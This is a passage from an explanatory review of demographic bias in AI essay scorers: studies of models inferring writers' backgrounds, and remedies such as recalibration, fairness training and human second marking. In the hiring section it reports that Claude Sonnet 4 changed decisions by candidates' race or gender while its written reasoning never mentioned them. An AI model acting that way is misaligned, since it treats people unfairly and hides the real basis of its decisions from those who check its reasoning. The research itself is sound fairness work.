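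When GPT-4o correctly guessed the writer's gender, its average scoring error was 0.30 points higher. The increase was almost the same for boys and girls, so it cannot be bias against either gender. One possible reason is that essays that reveal the writer's gender contain more personal stories, which GPT-4o scores differently from human raters.

Another limitation is that GPT-4o guessed the writer's background and scored the essay in separate sessions. This was a sensible way to keep the guess from directly influencing the score, but it means the study shows only that GPT-4o can guess a writer's background when asked. It may not do so when asked for a score.

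A better comparison would match essays on topic, human score and number of language errors, then test whether those that GPT-4o labels non-native still get lower scores. This would remove much of the overlap between the effect of recognising a writer's background and the effect of the writer's proficiency, although the essays could still differ in phrasing.

### What an older scorer's internal states revealed

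An earlier study, *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?* (Kwako and Ormerod, 2024), avoided the problem of separate sessions by examining the scorer's internal activity. Kwako and Ormerod fine-tuned XLNet, a 2019 language model, on about 12,400 PERSUADE essays and tested it on 10,356 others. Its scores agreed closely with the human scores (QWK = 0.864).

They then replaced the final layer, which produces the score, with one trained to predict the writer's group. The rest of the network stayed fixed, so the new layer could only use information that was already present during scoring. They measured its performance with kappa, which has the same scale as QWK.

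The internal activity mostly predicted gender, race, income and disability poorly. It also predicted ELL status poorly on most topics, with kappas of 0.33 or less, but the kappa for distance learning was 0.75. That topic also supplied most of the non-native writers for Yang and colleagues, so the strongest evidence of recognition in both studies may depend on something unusual about one set of essays.

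The scoring biases were small. Kwako and Ormerod compared pupils with the same human score and found that XLNet scored girls 0.06 standard deviations higher than boys and White pupils 0.07 higher than Black pupils. It scored English learners 0.10 lower than other pupils, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

Comparing topics gives a rough test of the recognition hypothesis. If recognition lowered English learners' scores, the penalty should be largest on topics where ELL status was easiest to predict from XLNet's internal activity. Across the 11 topics with both figures, the correlation is about −0.2, so there is no sign of this. On essays about driverless cars and the face on Mars, predictions of ELL status were no better than chance (a kappa of 0), yet the penalties were 0.37 and 0.33 standard deviations. On distance learning the penalty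 was 0.28.

This is only weak evidence against the hypothesis. The estimates for single topics are noisy, and a kappa of 0 can mean that there were too few English learners for the new layer to learn to identify them. Kwako and Ormerod say they cannot tell whether XLNet used the information when scoring.

### Identifying a writer's first language

Newer models can identify much more about a writer's background than whether they are a native speaker. Uluslu, Gales and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring L1 Backgrounds from L2 English with LLM Token Probabilities*, tested two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 on 900 TOEFL11 essays by speakers of nine first languages. They hid names, places, nationalities and non-English words so the models could not rely on obvious clues.

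Instead of asking for the writer's first language, they placed a sentence before the essay saying that an English learner with a particular first language had written it. They then calculated how probable the model found the essay's actual words:

score for a language = sum of log P(each word | the sentence naming that language, the earlier words)

The researchers scored each essay after a sentence that mentioned one of the nine languages, repeated this for every language, and chose the one with the highest score. For example, the model should give an essay without articles a higher probability after a sentence that mentions Japanese than after one that mentions French.

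The 70-billion-parameter Llama was right for 96.0% of the TOEFL essays, compared with 11% for random guessing. Its training data may have included these essays, but it was also right for 92.0% of 450 essays from the practice website Write & Improve, which were not public when Meta released the model.

Asking the smaller Llama directly was only about half as accurate as using the probability method, so a wrong or uncertain answer does not prove that a model lacks information about a writer's background. In the GPT-4o study, the model may have had this information about some of the non-native writers in the "unreliable" group.

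Recognition does not depend mainly on grammatical mistakes. In Uluslu, Gales and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces*, the researchers asked GPT-4o to identify the first languages of the Write & Improve writers before and after several kinds of editing:

| Version of the essay | GPT-4o's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 88.9% |
| Minimal corrections by people | 85.1% |
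| Minimal automatic corrections | 84.2% |
| Freer corrections by GPT-4o mini | 64.9% |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o mini | 28.7% |

One Hindi speaker's essay repeatedly used "As we know" and included the phrase "to live well in this world". Neither is a grammatical error, and both remained after the grammar was corrected. The paraphrase changed much of this wording, and GPT-4o then guessed that the writer's first language was Chinese. The accuracy of Qwen3.6-Plus, a 2026 model from Alibaba, also fell after paraphrasing, from 75.6% to 25.3%.

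A researcher could use these corrections to test whether recognising a writer's first language lowers the score, by scoring the original and minimally corrected essays and comparing the gaps between language groups. If the gaps disappeared after correction even though the model could still identify the languages, recognition alone would not be lowering scores. If the gaps remained, recognition could be the cause, but the model could also be giving lower scores for phrasing that the corrections left unchanged.

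Researchers could run the same test on the differences between language groups that Gayed found with Gemma 3. Gayed suggests examining misclassified essays to find which features the model responds to, and comparing several models to see whether others show the same pattern.

Models have more trouble recognising a writer's background when the writer is fluent. In *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, Utami and Sasano (2026) had models classify research abstracts into eight groups, including American and British English. After fine-tuning for the task, Qwen3-14B correctly classified 73% of abstracts from 2015 or earlier and 63% of those from 2023 to 2025. Without fine-tuning, its accuracy on the recent abstracts was 14.5%, barely above chance, and it often labelled the writers as American. A prompted scorer may therefore fail to recognise many highly proficient non-native writers, although school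 essays are very different from research abstracts.

### Information that a model does not use

A model's internal activity can contain information that has no effect on its score. For example, in a study of 25 scorers, Huang and colleagues found a distinct pattern of activity for the relevance of an essay's argument, but strengthening it had no detectable effect on the score. Strengthening the pattern for spelling and punctuation had the largest effect of the six they tested. They did not look for patterns related to the writer's identity.

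To show that a model uses information, researchers have to change its internal activity and see whether the output changes. This is called steering. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied steering to models that scored answers on a scale from 1 to 10. The researchers first added irrelevant notes to the answers. When a note attributed an answer to a member of a negatively viewed group, such as "an extremist", Llama 3.1 8B scored it 0.94 points lower on average.

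The researchers then identified the change in internal activity that came with several such notes. Adding this change to ordinary answers reproduced the lower scores, and subtracting it from answers with notes brought the scores almost back to normal. Random changes of the same size had less than a tenth of the effect.

This shows that the internal pattern is enough to change scores. Xu and colleagues do not claim that the model normally becomes biased this way. The notes they used also stated the identity openly, whereas an essay scorer would have to infer it.

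The closest precedent for inferred identity comes from hiring. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, removed names from résumés and added an affiliation with either a historically Black university, such as Howard, or a mostly white one, such as Georgetown. The models recommended interviews more often for candidates affiliated with the historically Black universities.

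Karvonen and Marks then suppressed the models' internal pattern for race, which they had found using a separate set of invented decisions. The bias fell, typically to below 2.5 percentage points. Because the pattern came from different material, the fall is good evidence that the models had inferred race from the university and used it.

In a hiring task, Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision on 63 résumés when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed, but its written reasoning never mentioned either. An essay scorer's explanation is therefore unlikely to show whether it recognised the writer's background. Equal decisions across demographic groups also don't prove that a model ignores identity internally. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) reports internal differences between demographic groups in another hiring task, even where the hiring decisions did not directly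 show them.

### An experiment that could establish the cause

None of these studies suppresses an inferred background inside an essay scorer and then scores the essays again. The hiring experiment suggests how to do it:

1. Give the model the same essays twice, once with a statement that the writer is a native speaker and once with a statement that the writer is an English learner. The average difference in internal activity is the "learner" pattern. Comparing real learners' essays with native speakers' essays would not work as well, because the pattern would also include language errors.
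2. Check that the pattern appears in unlabelled essays by non-native writers, including those with few errors.
3. Score the unlabelled essays normally, then score them again with the pattern suppressed.
4. Repeat the test with a random pattern of the same size.
5. Add the learner pattern to native speakers' essays and see whether their scores fall.

Karvonen and Marks suppressed a pattern by moving it to a neutral value instead of deleting it. If v is the model's internal activity, u is the pattern's direction (with length 1) and m is the midpoint between the two groups, the new activity is

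v′ = v − (v · u − m) × u

This removes the difference between the groups along that one direction and leaves the rest of the activity unchanged. The effect of recognition on the gap would then be

recognition effect = (average rise in non-native writers' scores) − (average rise in native writers' scores)

Suppose that, relative to human scores, a model marks non-native writers 0.24 points lower than native writers. If suppressing the pattern that encodes the writer's background raises non-native writers' scores by 0.20 points and leaves native writers' scores unchanged, recognition probably causes most of the gap. If neither group's scores change, the model is more likely to be reacting directly to the text, although it could also encode the writer's background in a different pattern.

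The main difficulty is that a model may represent "English learner" and "many language errors" in much the same way. Suppressing the learner pattern could then make the model overlook mistakes that count under the rubric. A researcher could check for this by adding misspellings to some essays and comparing how much they lower the score with and without the suppression. If they lower it less with the suppression, a rise in non-native writers' scores would not be clear evidence that the model had recognised their background.

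The experiment also requires access to the model's internal activity, so outside researchers cannot run it on GPT-4o. Gayed's version of Gemma 3, whose weights are public, would be a good candidate.

For closed models, a researcher could add true and false labels to the essays, marking the writer as native or non-native. If a model already infers that a writer is non-native, a true label should change the score very little, while a false "native" label should raise it.

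In *Native Design Bias*, Reusens, Borchert and colleagues (2024) used a similar method on tasks other than essay scoring. When they told Claude 3 Sonnet that a user was non-native, its accuracy on questions with objective answers fell from about 87% to 63%, whether the label was true or false. This was partly because the model sometimes replied in other languages, such as Spanish. GPT-4o's accuracy stayed at 93% to 94% whatever the label. Models may show less bias when a prompt states an identity openly, so this method is less conclusive than suppressing the pattern directly.

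## Remedies that have been tried

Graders can try to reduce a scoring gap without knowing its cause. The easiest remedies change only the prompt, while changing a model's training takes many human-scored essays. Correcting the final scores also takes human scores, but it works even with a closed model such as GPT-4o.

### Withholding names and labels

The simplest remedy is to delete the writer's name and leave race, income and language status out of the prompt. This removes the direct effect of those details, but cues in the writing can still affect the score. In Johnson and Zhang's study, GPT-4o deducted extra points from Asian American students even though it received no information about the writers.

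*Demographic Metadata as Construct-Irrelevant Noise in DistilBERT-Based Automated Essay Scoring* tested the effect of giving a scoring model demographic information about the writer. The researchers trained two versions of DistilBERT, a compact relative of BERT, on ASAP 2.0. One version received only the topic and the essay. The other also received the writer's race, gender, disability, English-language-learner status and economic status. Adding this information lowered QWK from 0.727 to 0.656. Of the 19 pairs of groups compared, the number with no significant difference in scoring error fell from 15 to 12.

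The version with labels scored English learners 0.31 points above the human average and other pupils 0.24 above it. Without labels, the figures were 0.14 and 0.11. The researchers describe the increase as a systematic bias in favour of disadvantaged groups. Compression could explain much of it, because a less accurate model tends to bunch its scores more, and most of the groups that gained points had low human scores. The comparison may also be slightly unfair to the version with labels, because the researchers chose the training settings using the other version. Still, the result gives developers no reason to include labels.

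Names in essays may affect scorers of this kind less. According to the same paper, Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues (2024) swapped names associated with different ethnic groups in essays and found no apparent effect on BERT-based scorers.

### Instructions and scored examples

Telling a model to ignore style has not reliably worked. It did not prevent the wording penalties that Jadhav and colleagues found, and in Siedahmed and colleagues' controlled trial it seemed to make GPT-4o more lenient towards everyone. These trials concerned style and dialect, so they don't show whether telling a model to ignore race or gender would help.

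Scored examples show the model what a 2 or a 5 looks like, which can correct a scorer that is too harsh on everyone. Whether they also narrow gaps between groups is unclear, because the two GPT-4o studies with and without examples differed in too many other ways. In *Bridging the LLM Accessibility Divide?* (2025), when the prompt included examples, every model except OLMo 2 had fairly similar errors for Asian and non-Asian writers, and for older and younger ones. The differences reached 5% for two essay types, commentaries and suggestions. These results are encouraging, but they don't establish that the examples narrowed the gaps.

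Yang and colleagues suggest choosing example essays by writers from varied backgrounds, but they have not tested this. The idea is plausible because an example that contains several unidiomatic phrases and has a score of 5 would show the model that such phrases are compatible with a high score. Random selection will often leave out non-native speakers. If native speakers wrote 90% of the available essays, three randomly chosen examples would all come from native speakers about 73% of the time.

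A proper trial would use two prompts whose example essays have the same scores and topics but come from different kinds of writers. The model would score the same essays with both prompts, and the researchers would compare the change in each group's average error. They would need to repeat this with several sets of examples, because one unusual example could shift the results.

### Scoring traits separately

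A single overall score can hide a harsh judgement of grammar. Asking the model to score each trait separately reveals it and lets a teacher disregard the grammar score when an assignment is only about ideas.

*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* tested trait scoring on ELLIPSE, whose writers are all English learners. The best of its five models, Llama 3.1 70B, produced these results on a scale from 1 to 5 when the prompt listed only the names of the traits:

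| Trait | Average error | QWK |
|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | −0.12 | 0.57 |
| Syntax | −0.48 | 0.41 |
| Vocabulary | −0.55 | 0.28 |
| Phraseology | −0.74 | 0.25 |
| Grammar | −1.04 | 0.20 |
| Conventions | −1.05 | 0.22 |

The model scored cohesion almost as generously as the human raters did, but it scored grammar and conventions about a point lower than they did. The researchers suggest that it may have applied a native speaker's standard because the prompt did not identify the writers as learners. A prompt could include this information about everyone taking a test without labelling any individual. This would be easy to try, but the study did not test it.

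Adding the full rubric made the cohesion scores worse, with an average error of −0.55. On ASAP 2.0, where the model gave only an overall score, the full rubric reduced the average error from −0.39 to −0.05 and raised QWK from 0.53 to 0.60. A prompt that works well for overall scores may therefore be a poor choice for scoring traits such as cohesion.

Experiments by Huang and colleagues on models' internal activity suggest that scoring traits separately does not guarantee that a grammar error affects only the grammar score. The researchers describe how the Duolingo English Test limits this problem by letting each model rating count towards only one component of the writing score. This caps the influence of any one rating, but poor grammar could still lower a rating meant to measure relevance.

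The ELLIPSE study did not compare learners with native speakers, or learners with different first languages with each other, so there is no direct evidence that trait scoring reduces a gap between groups. Trait scoring is still a good way to find harshness towards learners' language.

### Adding generated essays to the training data

A fine-tuned scorer may perform badly for groups that wrote few of its training essays. Schaller and colleagues (2024) trained scorers on German secondary school essays, using samples skewed towards pupils with higher or lower cognitive ability. Yang and colleagues report that these scorers showed no bias but were much less accurate for pupils unlike those in the training sample. An unbalanced sample can therefore make scores erratic even if the errors average out.

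Developers can choose training texts more carefully. Sha and colleagues (2022) used active sampling, which selects texts during training instead of adding as many as possible. Yang and colleagues summarise this line of work as showing that carefully designed samples made language models less sensitive to demographic attributes and improved fairness. The task was to classify educational texts, though, so the result may not carry over to essay scores.

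If there are too few essays to choose from, a language model can write more. Badola and colleagues tried this in an August 2026 ETS memorandum. They showed GPT-4 and GPT-4o five PERSUADE essays by pupils from one racial or ethnic group, all with the same human score, and asked the models to guess the group, then write new essays in the same manner and at the same level. The researchers added about 1,200 to 3,000 of these essays to the 10,875 real ones and retrained a small DeBERTa scorer. They left out the essays generated from white pupils' examples because white pupils were already well represented.

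The table shows standardised mean differences, where a positive number means that the scorer gave higher scores than the human raters did. The last column is the difference between the groups with the highest and lowest values.

| Training essays | QWK | Asian | Black | Hispanic | Other | White | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real essays only | 0.826 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
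| With GPT-4 essays, group guessed correctly | 0.826 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| With GPT-4 essays, group guessed wrongly | 0.829 | 0.02 | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| With GPT-4o essays, group guessed correctly | 0.825 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| With GPT-4o essays, group guessed wrongly | 0.833 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

The generated essays made the scorer less generous overall, but the spread between groups stayed the same or grew, even though Badola and colleagues conclude that the essays helped to reduce bias. White pupils' scores also moved closer to the human scores, although the researchers had added no essays imitating those pupils' writing, so the added essays seem to have recalibrated the scorer for everyone.

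It is also unclear whether the essays captured how any group writes. The models guessed the right group for about a third of the essays, compared with about a fifth if their guesses had been unrelated to the examples. GPT-4 tended to guess Asian and GPT-4o tended to guess white, whatever the examples. Essays based on wrong guesses worked at least as well as those based on correct ones, but there were also more than twice as many essays based on wrong guesses.

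The experiment needs another control, in which the models write the same number of essays without any reference to race. It also needs repeated training runs, because the table appears to report only one run for each set of essays, and a second run with the same data could shift the averages by a few hundredths.

Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4 or GPT-4o to write essays at every score level, without targeting any racial group. They trained a separate scorer for each of seven PERSUADE topics, with and without these essays. The scorers trained only on students' essays tended to overscore Asian/Pacific Islander students. Adding the generated essays reduced this overscoring on all seven topics. On the driverless cars topic, the difference between these students' standardised machine and human scores fell from above 0.2 to about 0.1.

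The test sets included only 15 to 43 essays by these students on each topic, so the size of any single reduction is uncertain. But a reduction on all seven topics is harder to attribute to chance. The generated essays had nothing to do with race, so they most likely helped by giving the scorers more examples of essays with rare scores, such as 1, 5 and 6.

This improvement sometimes came with lower accuracy. Adding GPT-4o's essays to training data that already included all the pupils' essays lowered QWK on six of the seven topics. Most of the losses were small, but QWK on "A Cowboy Who Rode the Waves" fell from 0.765 to 0.610, so a remedy that helped a small group made scores less reliable for everyone who wrote on that topic. Adding GPT-4's essays instead raised QWK on five topics.

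Real essays were more useful than generated ones. When Zhang and colleagues started with a fifth of the pupils' essays, doubling the number of real essays raised QWK on five topics, while adding almost three times as many GPT-4 essays raised it on three. One possible reason is that no human scored the generated essays. Each entered the training data with the score GPT-4 had been told to aim for. Scorers trained on all the pupils' essays often disagreed with these labels, with QWKs between 0.29 and 0.69.

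### Changing what training rewards

Ordinary fine-tuning rewards a scorer only for matching the human scores, so developers can change the objective to reward fairness too. One option is reweighting, which makes each essay from a small group count more. Another is adversarial training. A second network tries to predict the writer's group from the scorer's internal activity, and the scorer learns to match human scores while making that prediction harder:

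scorer's loss = scoring error − λ × (second network's error in predicting the group)

A larger λ puts more emphasis on hiding the writer's group. But English learners have lower average scores, so a scorer that removes every trace of ELL status will also lose information about the quality of the English.

*Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning* (2022) reduces this conflict by also giving the second network the correct answer for each text. The network can then detect traces of the group that the answer doesn't explain. This method improved the balance between accuracy and fairness in classifying tweets and biographies. In essay scoring, the human score could serve as the correct answer. The method needs group labels during training but not afterwards, so a school would not have to supply them with each essay.

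*Mitigating Bias in Automated Essay Scoring for ESL Learners via Contrastive Learning* tested several methods on essays. Its own method trains the model to represent equally good essays similarly, whoever wrote them. The model turns each essay into a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. Each training step uses three essays:

- an anchor, A, such as a native speaker's essay
- a positive match, P, from the other language group with almost the same human score
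- a negative match, N, from either group with a clearly different score

The model then minimises the triplet loss:

loss = max(0, d(A, P) − d(A, N) + margin)

Here d is the distance between two essays. If the margin is 1, and A is 1.5 from P and 2.0 from N, the loss is 1.5 − 2.0 + 1, or 0.5. Training moves P closer to A or N further away until the loss reaches zero, which happens when N is at least 1 further from A than P is. The researchers built about 34,000 of these triplets, then trained a final layer to turn the points into scores.

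The comparison used the same DeBERTa model for every method. The gap below is how much more generously the model scored native speakers than English learners on essays that human raters scored above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training method | QWK | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.728 | 0.103 |
| Reweighting | 0.732 | 0.094 |
| Adversarial training | 0.701 | 0.071 |
| Contrastive training | 0.756 | 0.062 |

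Adversarial training narrowed the gap but reduced accuracy, while contrastive training improved both. Doubling the contrastive margin to 2 removed this advantage, leaving a gap of 0.064 and lowering QWK to 0.718, below that of ordinary fine-tuning. Contrastive training also lowered scores by about 0.03 overall, or roughly 0.15 points on a six-point scale, so narrowing the gap this way would lower some writers' scores.

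The choice of base model affected the gap more than any of these methods did. With ordinary fine-tuning, RoBERTa, another relative of BERT, had a gap of 0.203, about twice DeBERTa's. A developer could therefore gain more by comparing base models than by applying a fairness method to a poor one.

These results may not transfer well to a real test, because the researchers combined two collections of essays with different rubrics. All the native speakers' essays came from ASAP 2.0, where raters judged arguments based on sources. About two-thirds of the learners' essays came from ELLIPSE, where raters judged mainly language. A matched pair could consist of a native speaker's well-argued essay and a learner's fluent essay with a similar score. Part of the gap may come from the difference between the collections, and the training may have taught the model to ignore that difference.

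Because of rater noise, even a perfect scorer would show a small gap here, so a method that reduced the gap to zero could overscore learners.

The researchers also examined 214 essays by learners that the model had scored too low after ordinary fine-tuning but scored correctly after contrastive training. These essays had longer sentences than the average learner's essay (21.8 words compared with 16.2) and more subordinate clauses. The researchers infer that the original model had mistaken complex sentences for errors. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but because they selected only essays whose scores had been corrected, they cannot show how often contrastive training also raised the score of an essay that deserved a low one.

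Developers could in principle use the same objectives to train a larger open-weight model such as Gemma 3, but a teacher cannot apply them to a chatbot through a prompt.

### Recalibrating everyone's scores

A school or testing company can also leave the model unchanged and adjust its scores. It needs a sample of essays scored by both the model and people, and can then apply the same adjustment rule to every writer's scores.

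The simplest correction adds a constant to every score. Llama 3.1 70B scored grammar on ELLIPSE an average of 1.04 points too low, so the correction would add 1.04 to each grammar score. Calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, QWK would rise from 0.20 to about 0.49. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* recommends this approach but does not test it on new essays.

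The study calculated how many essays are needed to detect that an average error is not zero. Five were enough for Llama's grammar scores. Its overall scores on ASAP 2.0, where the average error was only −0.05, required 515 essays in one part of the collection and 1,460 in the other. Measuring an error well takes far more essays than detecting it. The grammar errors had a standard deviation of about 0.6, so an estimate of the average error from five essays would have a margin of error of at least half a point.

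Adding a constant to every score does not change the gap between groups. In Johnson and Zhang's study, for example, raising all of GPT-4o's scores by 0.9 points would still leave Asian American students about 0.2 points short.

If compression causes the gap, stretching the scores can remove it. Suppose the human scores have a standard deviation of 1, the model's scores rise by an average of 0.6 points for each 1-point rise in the human score, and the model's random errors have a standard deviation of 0.5. Dividing each model score's distance from the average by 0.6 restores the full range and closes the gap between groups, but it also enlarges the random errors from 0.5 to 0.83. Individual scores therefore become less accurate, with the typical total error rising from 0.64 to 0.83.

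Stretching scores by a constant factor assumes the distortion follows a straight line. If GPT-4o was especially harsh only on the best essays, correcting its scores would require a curve. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (Morandi, 2026) compared a linear correction with a flexible one that can fit curves. With 100 human-scored examples, the linear method reproduced the distribution of human scores about twice as well. With 1,500, the flexible method was better on every measure, because the linear one had stopped improving long before. The test used UltraFeedback, a collection of rated chatbot answers, so the number of examples needed for essays could differ.

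A calibration sample of 100 essays is also too small to check the results for minorities. Asian students wrote about 4% of the PERSUADE essays that Badola and colleagues used, so such a sample would include about four of their essays. If errors have a standard deviation of 0.7, estimating the error gap between two groups to within 0.1 points takes nearly 400 human-scored essays from each group.

### Correcting scores by group

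If a gap remains after recalibration, a grader could subtract each group's average error from its members' scores:

corrected score = machine score − average error for the writer's group

In Johnson and Zhang's study, correcting each group's scores separately would add about 1.1 points to Asian American students' scores and 0.9 to those of the other main groups, making the average errors equal. But if an Asian American student and a white student handed in identical essays and GPT-4o gave both a 3, their corrected scores would be 4.1 and 3.9. With a pass mark of 4, only the Asian American student would pass.

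The objection to correcting scores by group is that a score should depend on the essay, not on the writer's origin. Supporters can reply that uncorrected scores already depend on origin indirectly. If the model marks down phrasing that is common in one group, a machine score of 3 from that group represents, on average, a better essay than a 3 from another. The correction makes the same score represent the same average quality in both groups.

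That reply works only if the penalty falls roughly evenly across the group. Suppose 40% of its members use phrasing that lowers their scores by 0.5 points, and the other 60% lose nothing. The average penalty is 0.2 points. Adding 0.2 to everyone's score leaves the first set of writers 0.3 points too low and the rest 0.2 points too high. The averages then look fair, but most individual scores are less accurate than before.

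The reply also fails if compression caused the gap, because equally good essays then lose the same amount whoever wrote them. An extra 0.2 points for all Asian American students would favour the average writers among them and still leave the best ones underscored. Recalibrating everyone's scores would correct the compression without using race, so it makes sense to try that before any correction by group.

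Gayed would correct first-language offsets only if they were shown to reflect bias and not proficiency. Corrections are also difficult in practice because a grader would need to know each writer's group when calculating the score, which conflicts with withholding labels. Economic and disability status are missing for 16.2% of the essays in ASAP 2.0, and it is unclear which correction those pupils should get. Testing programmes must also normally apply the same scoring rules to everyone.

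A compromise is to use group information to design the rule but not to apply it. Yao, Haberman and Zhang (2019), in *Penalized Best Linear Prediction of True Test Scores*, developed a method of this kind for predicting true scores from observed scores and other test data. An ordinary predictor chooses weights that minimise the average squared error. Theirs adds a penalty to make the predictions work more alike across demographic groups. A simple version of such an objective is:

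average squared error + λ × (sum of each group's squared average error)

When λ is zero, only accuracy matters. As λ grows, the formula puts less weight on a feature, such as a count of unusual phrases, if relying on it makes one group's scores too low. Everyone's score still comes from the same formula, so identical essays with identical human scores get the same result. The average error also grows, because the formula makes less use of features that help to predict scores for most writers.

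The ETS report *Prediction of Writing True Scores in Automated Scoring of Essays* (2019) applied ordinary and penalised predictors to the writing sections of the TOEFL, the GRE (a graduate admissions test) and Praxis Core (a test for future teachers). These predictors combine human scores with computer-generated features. A language model's score could replace one of those features, but the report predates scoring with chatbots.

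### Human second marking

A human second marker can correct errors that no general rule would fix, such as a low score for an unusual but excellent essay. How much this reduces a gap between groups depends on how many essays people mark. Suppose a model scores every essay from one group 0.2 points too low, and human markers treat the groups equally. If people replace the model's score on a random 20% of essays, the gap falls to 0.16 points. If a person marks every essay and the final score is the average of the two, the gap falls to 0.1 points, but the school saves little human work.

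Human raters' time is better spent on the essays the model is least certain about. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) recounts that the Intelligent Essay Assessor, a scoring program that predates chatbots, sent low-confidence cases to human raters. In later work on short answers, sending uncertain cases to people eliminated serious scoring errors on about half the test data.

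The method needs a trustworthy measure of confidence, and Plasencia-Calaña notes that language models typically lack one. *CHiL(L)Grader* (Raikote, Randl and colleagues, 2026) addresses this in short-answer grading with temperature scaling. A model gives each possible grade a raw value and converts the values into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides the values by a constant before the conversion. If three grades have values of 2, 1 and 0, the model's confidence in the top one is 67%. Dividing the values by 2 lowers it to 51%. Developers use human-graded answers to choose the constant so that, for example, about 80% of the grades given with 80% confidence are correct.

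The system grades an answer automatically if its confidence is high and passes the rest to people. QWK was 0.347 higher for the answers it kept than for those it passed on, so its confidence helped identify unreliable grades.

That result concerns accuracy, and a model can be confident in a biased score. Llama deducted almost the same amount from nearly every informal essay, which suggests a consistent reaction rather than uncertainty. Confidence-based marking would probably catch many random errors but miss a systematic penalty like this. If the human grader marked a random sample of essays from every group as well as the uncertain ones, they might detect such a penalty, and their scores could then be used for recalibration.

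The model's scores may also be less certain for some groups, such as English learners, whose essays would then go to human markers more often. This could make these students' scores more accurate, but they might wait longer for results, and any prejudice among the markers would affect them most.

Replacing the second marker with another model is cheaper but offers less protection. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* tests this arrangement, in which a small model outputs a confidence level and passes difficult cases to another language model. But two models can make the same errors, as Corsi and colleagues found with psychology coursework, so agreement between them is weak evidence that a score is fair.
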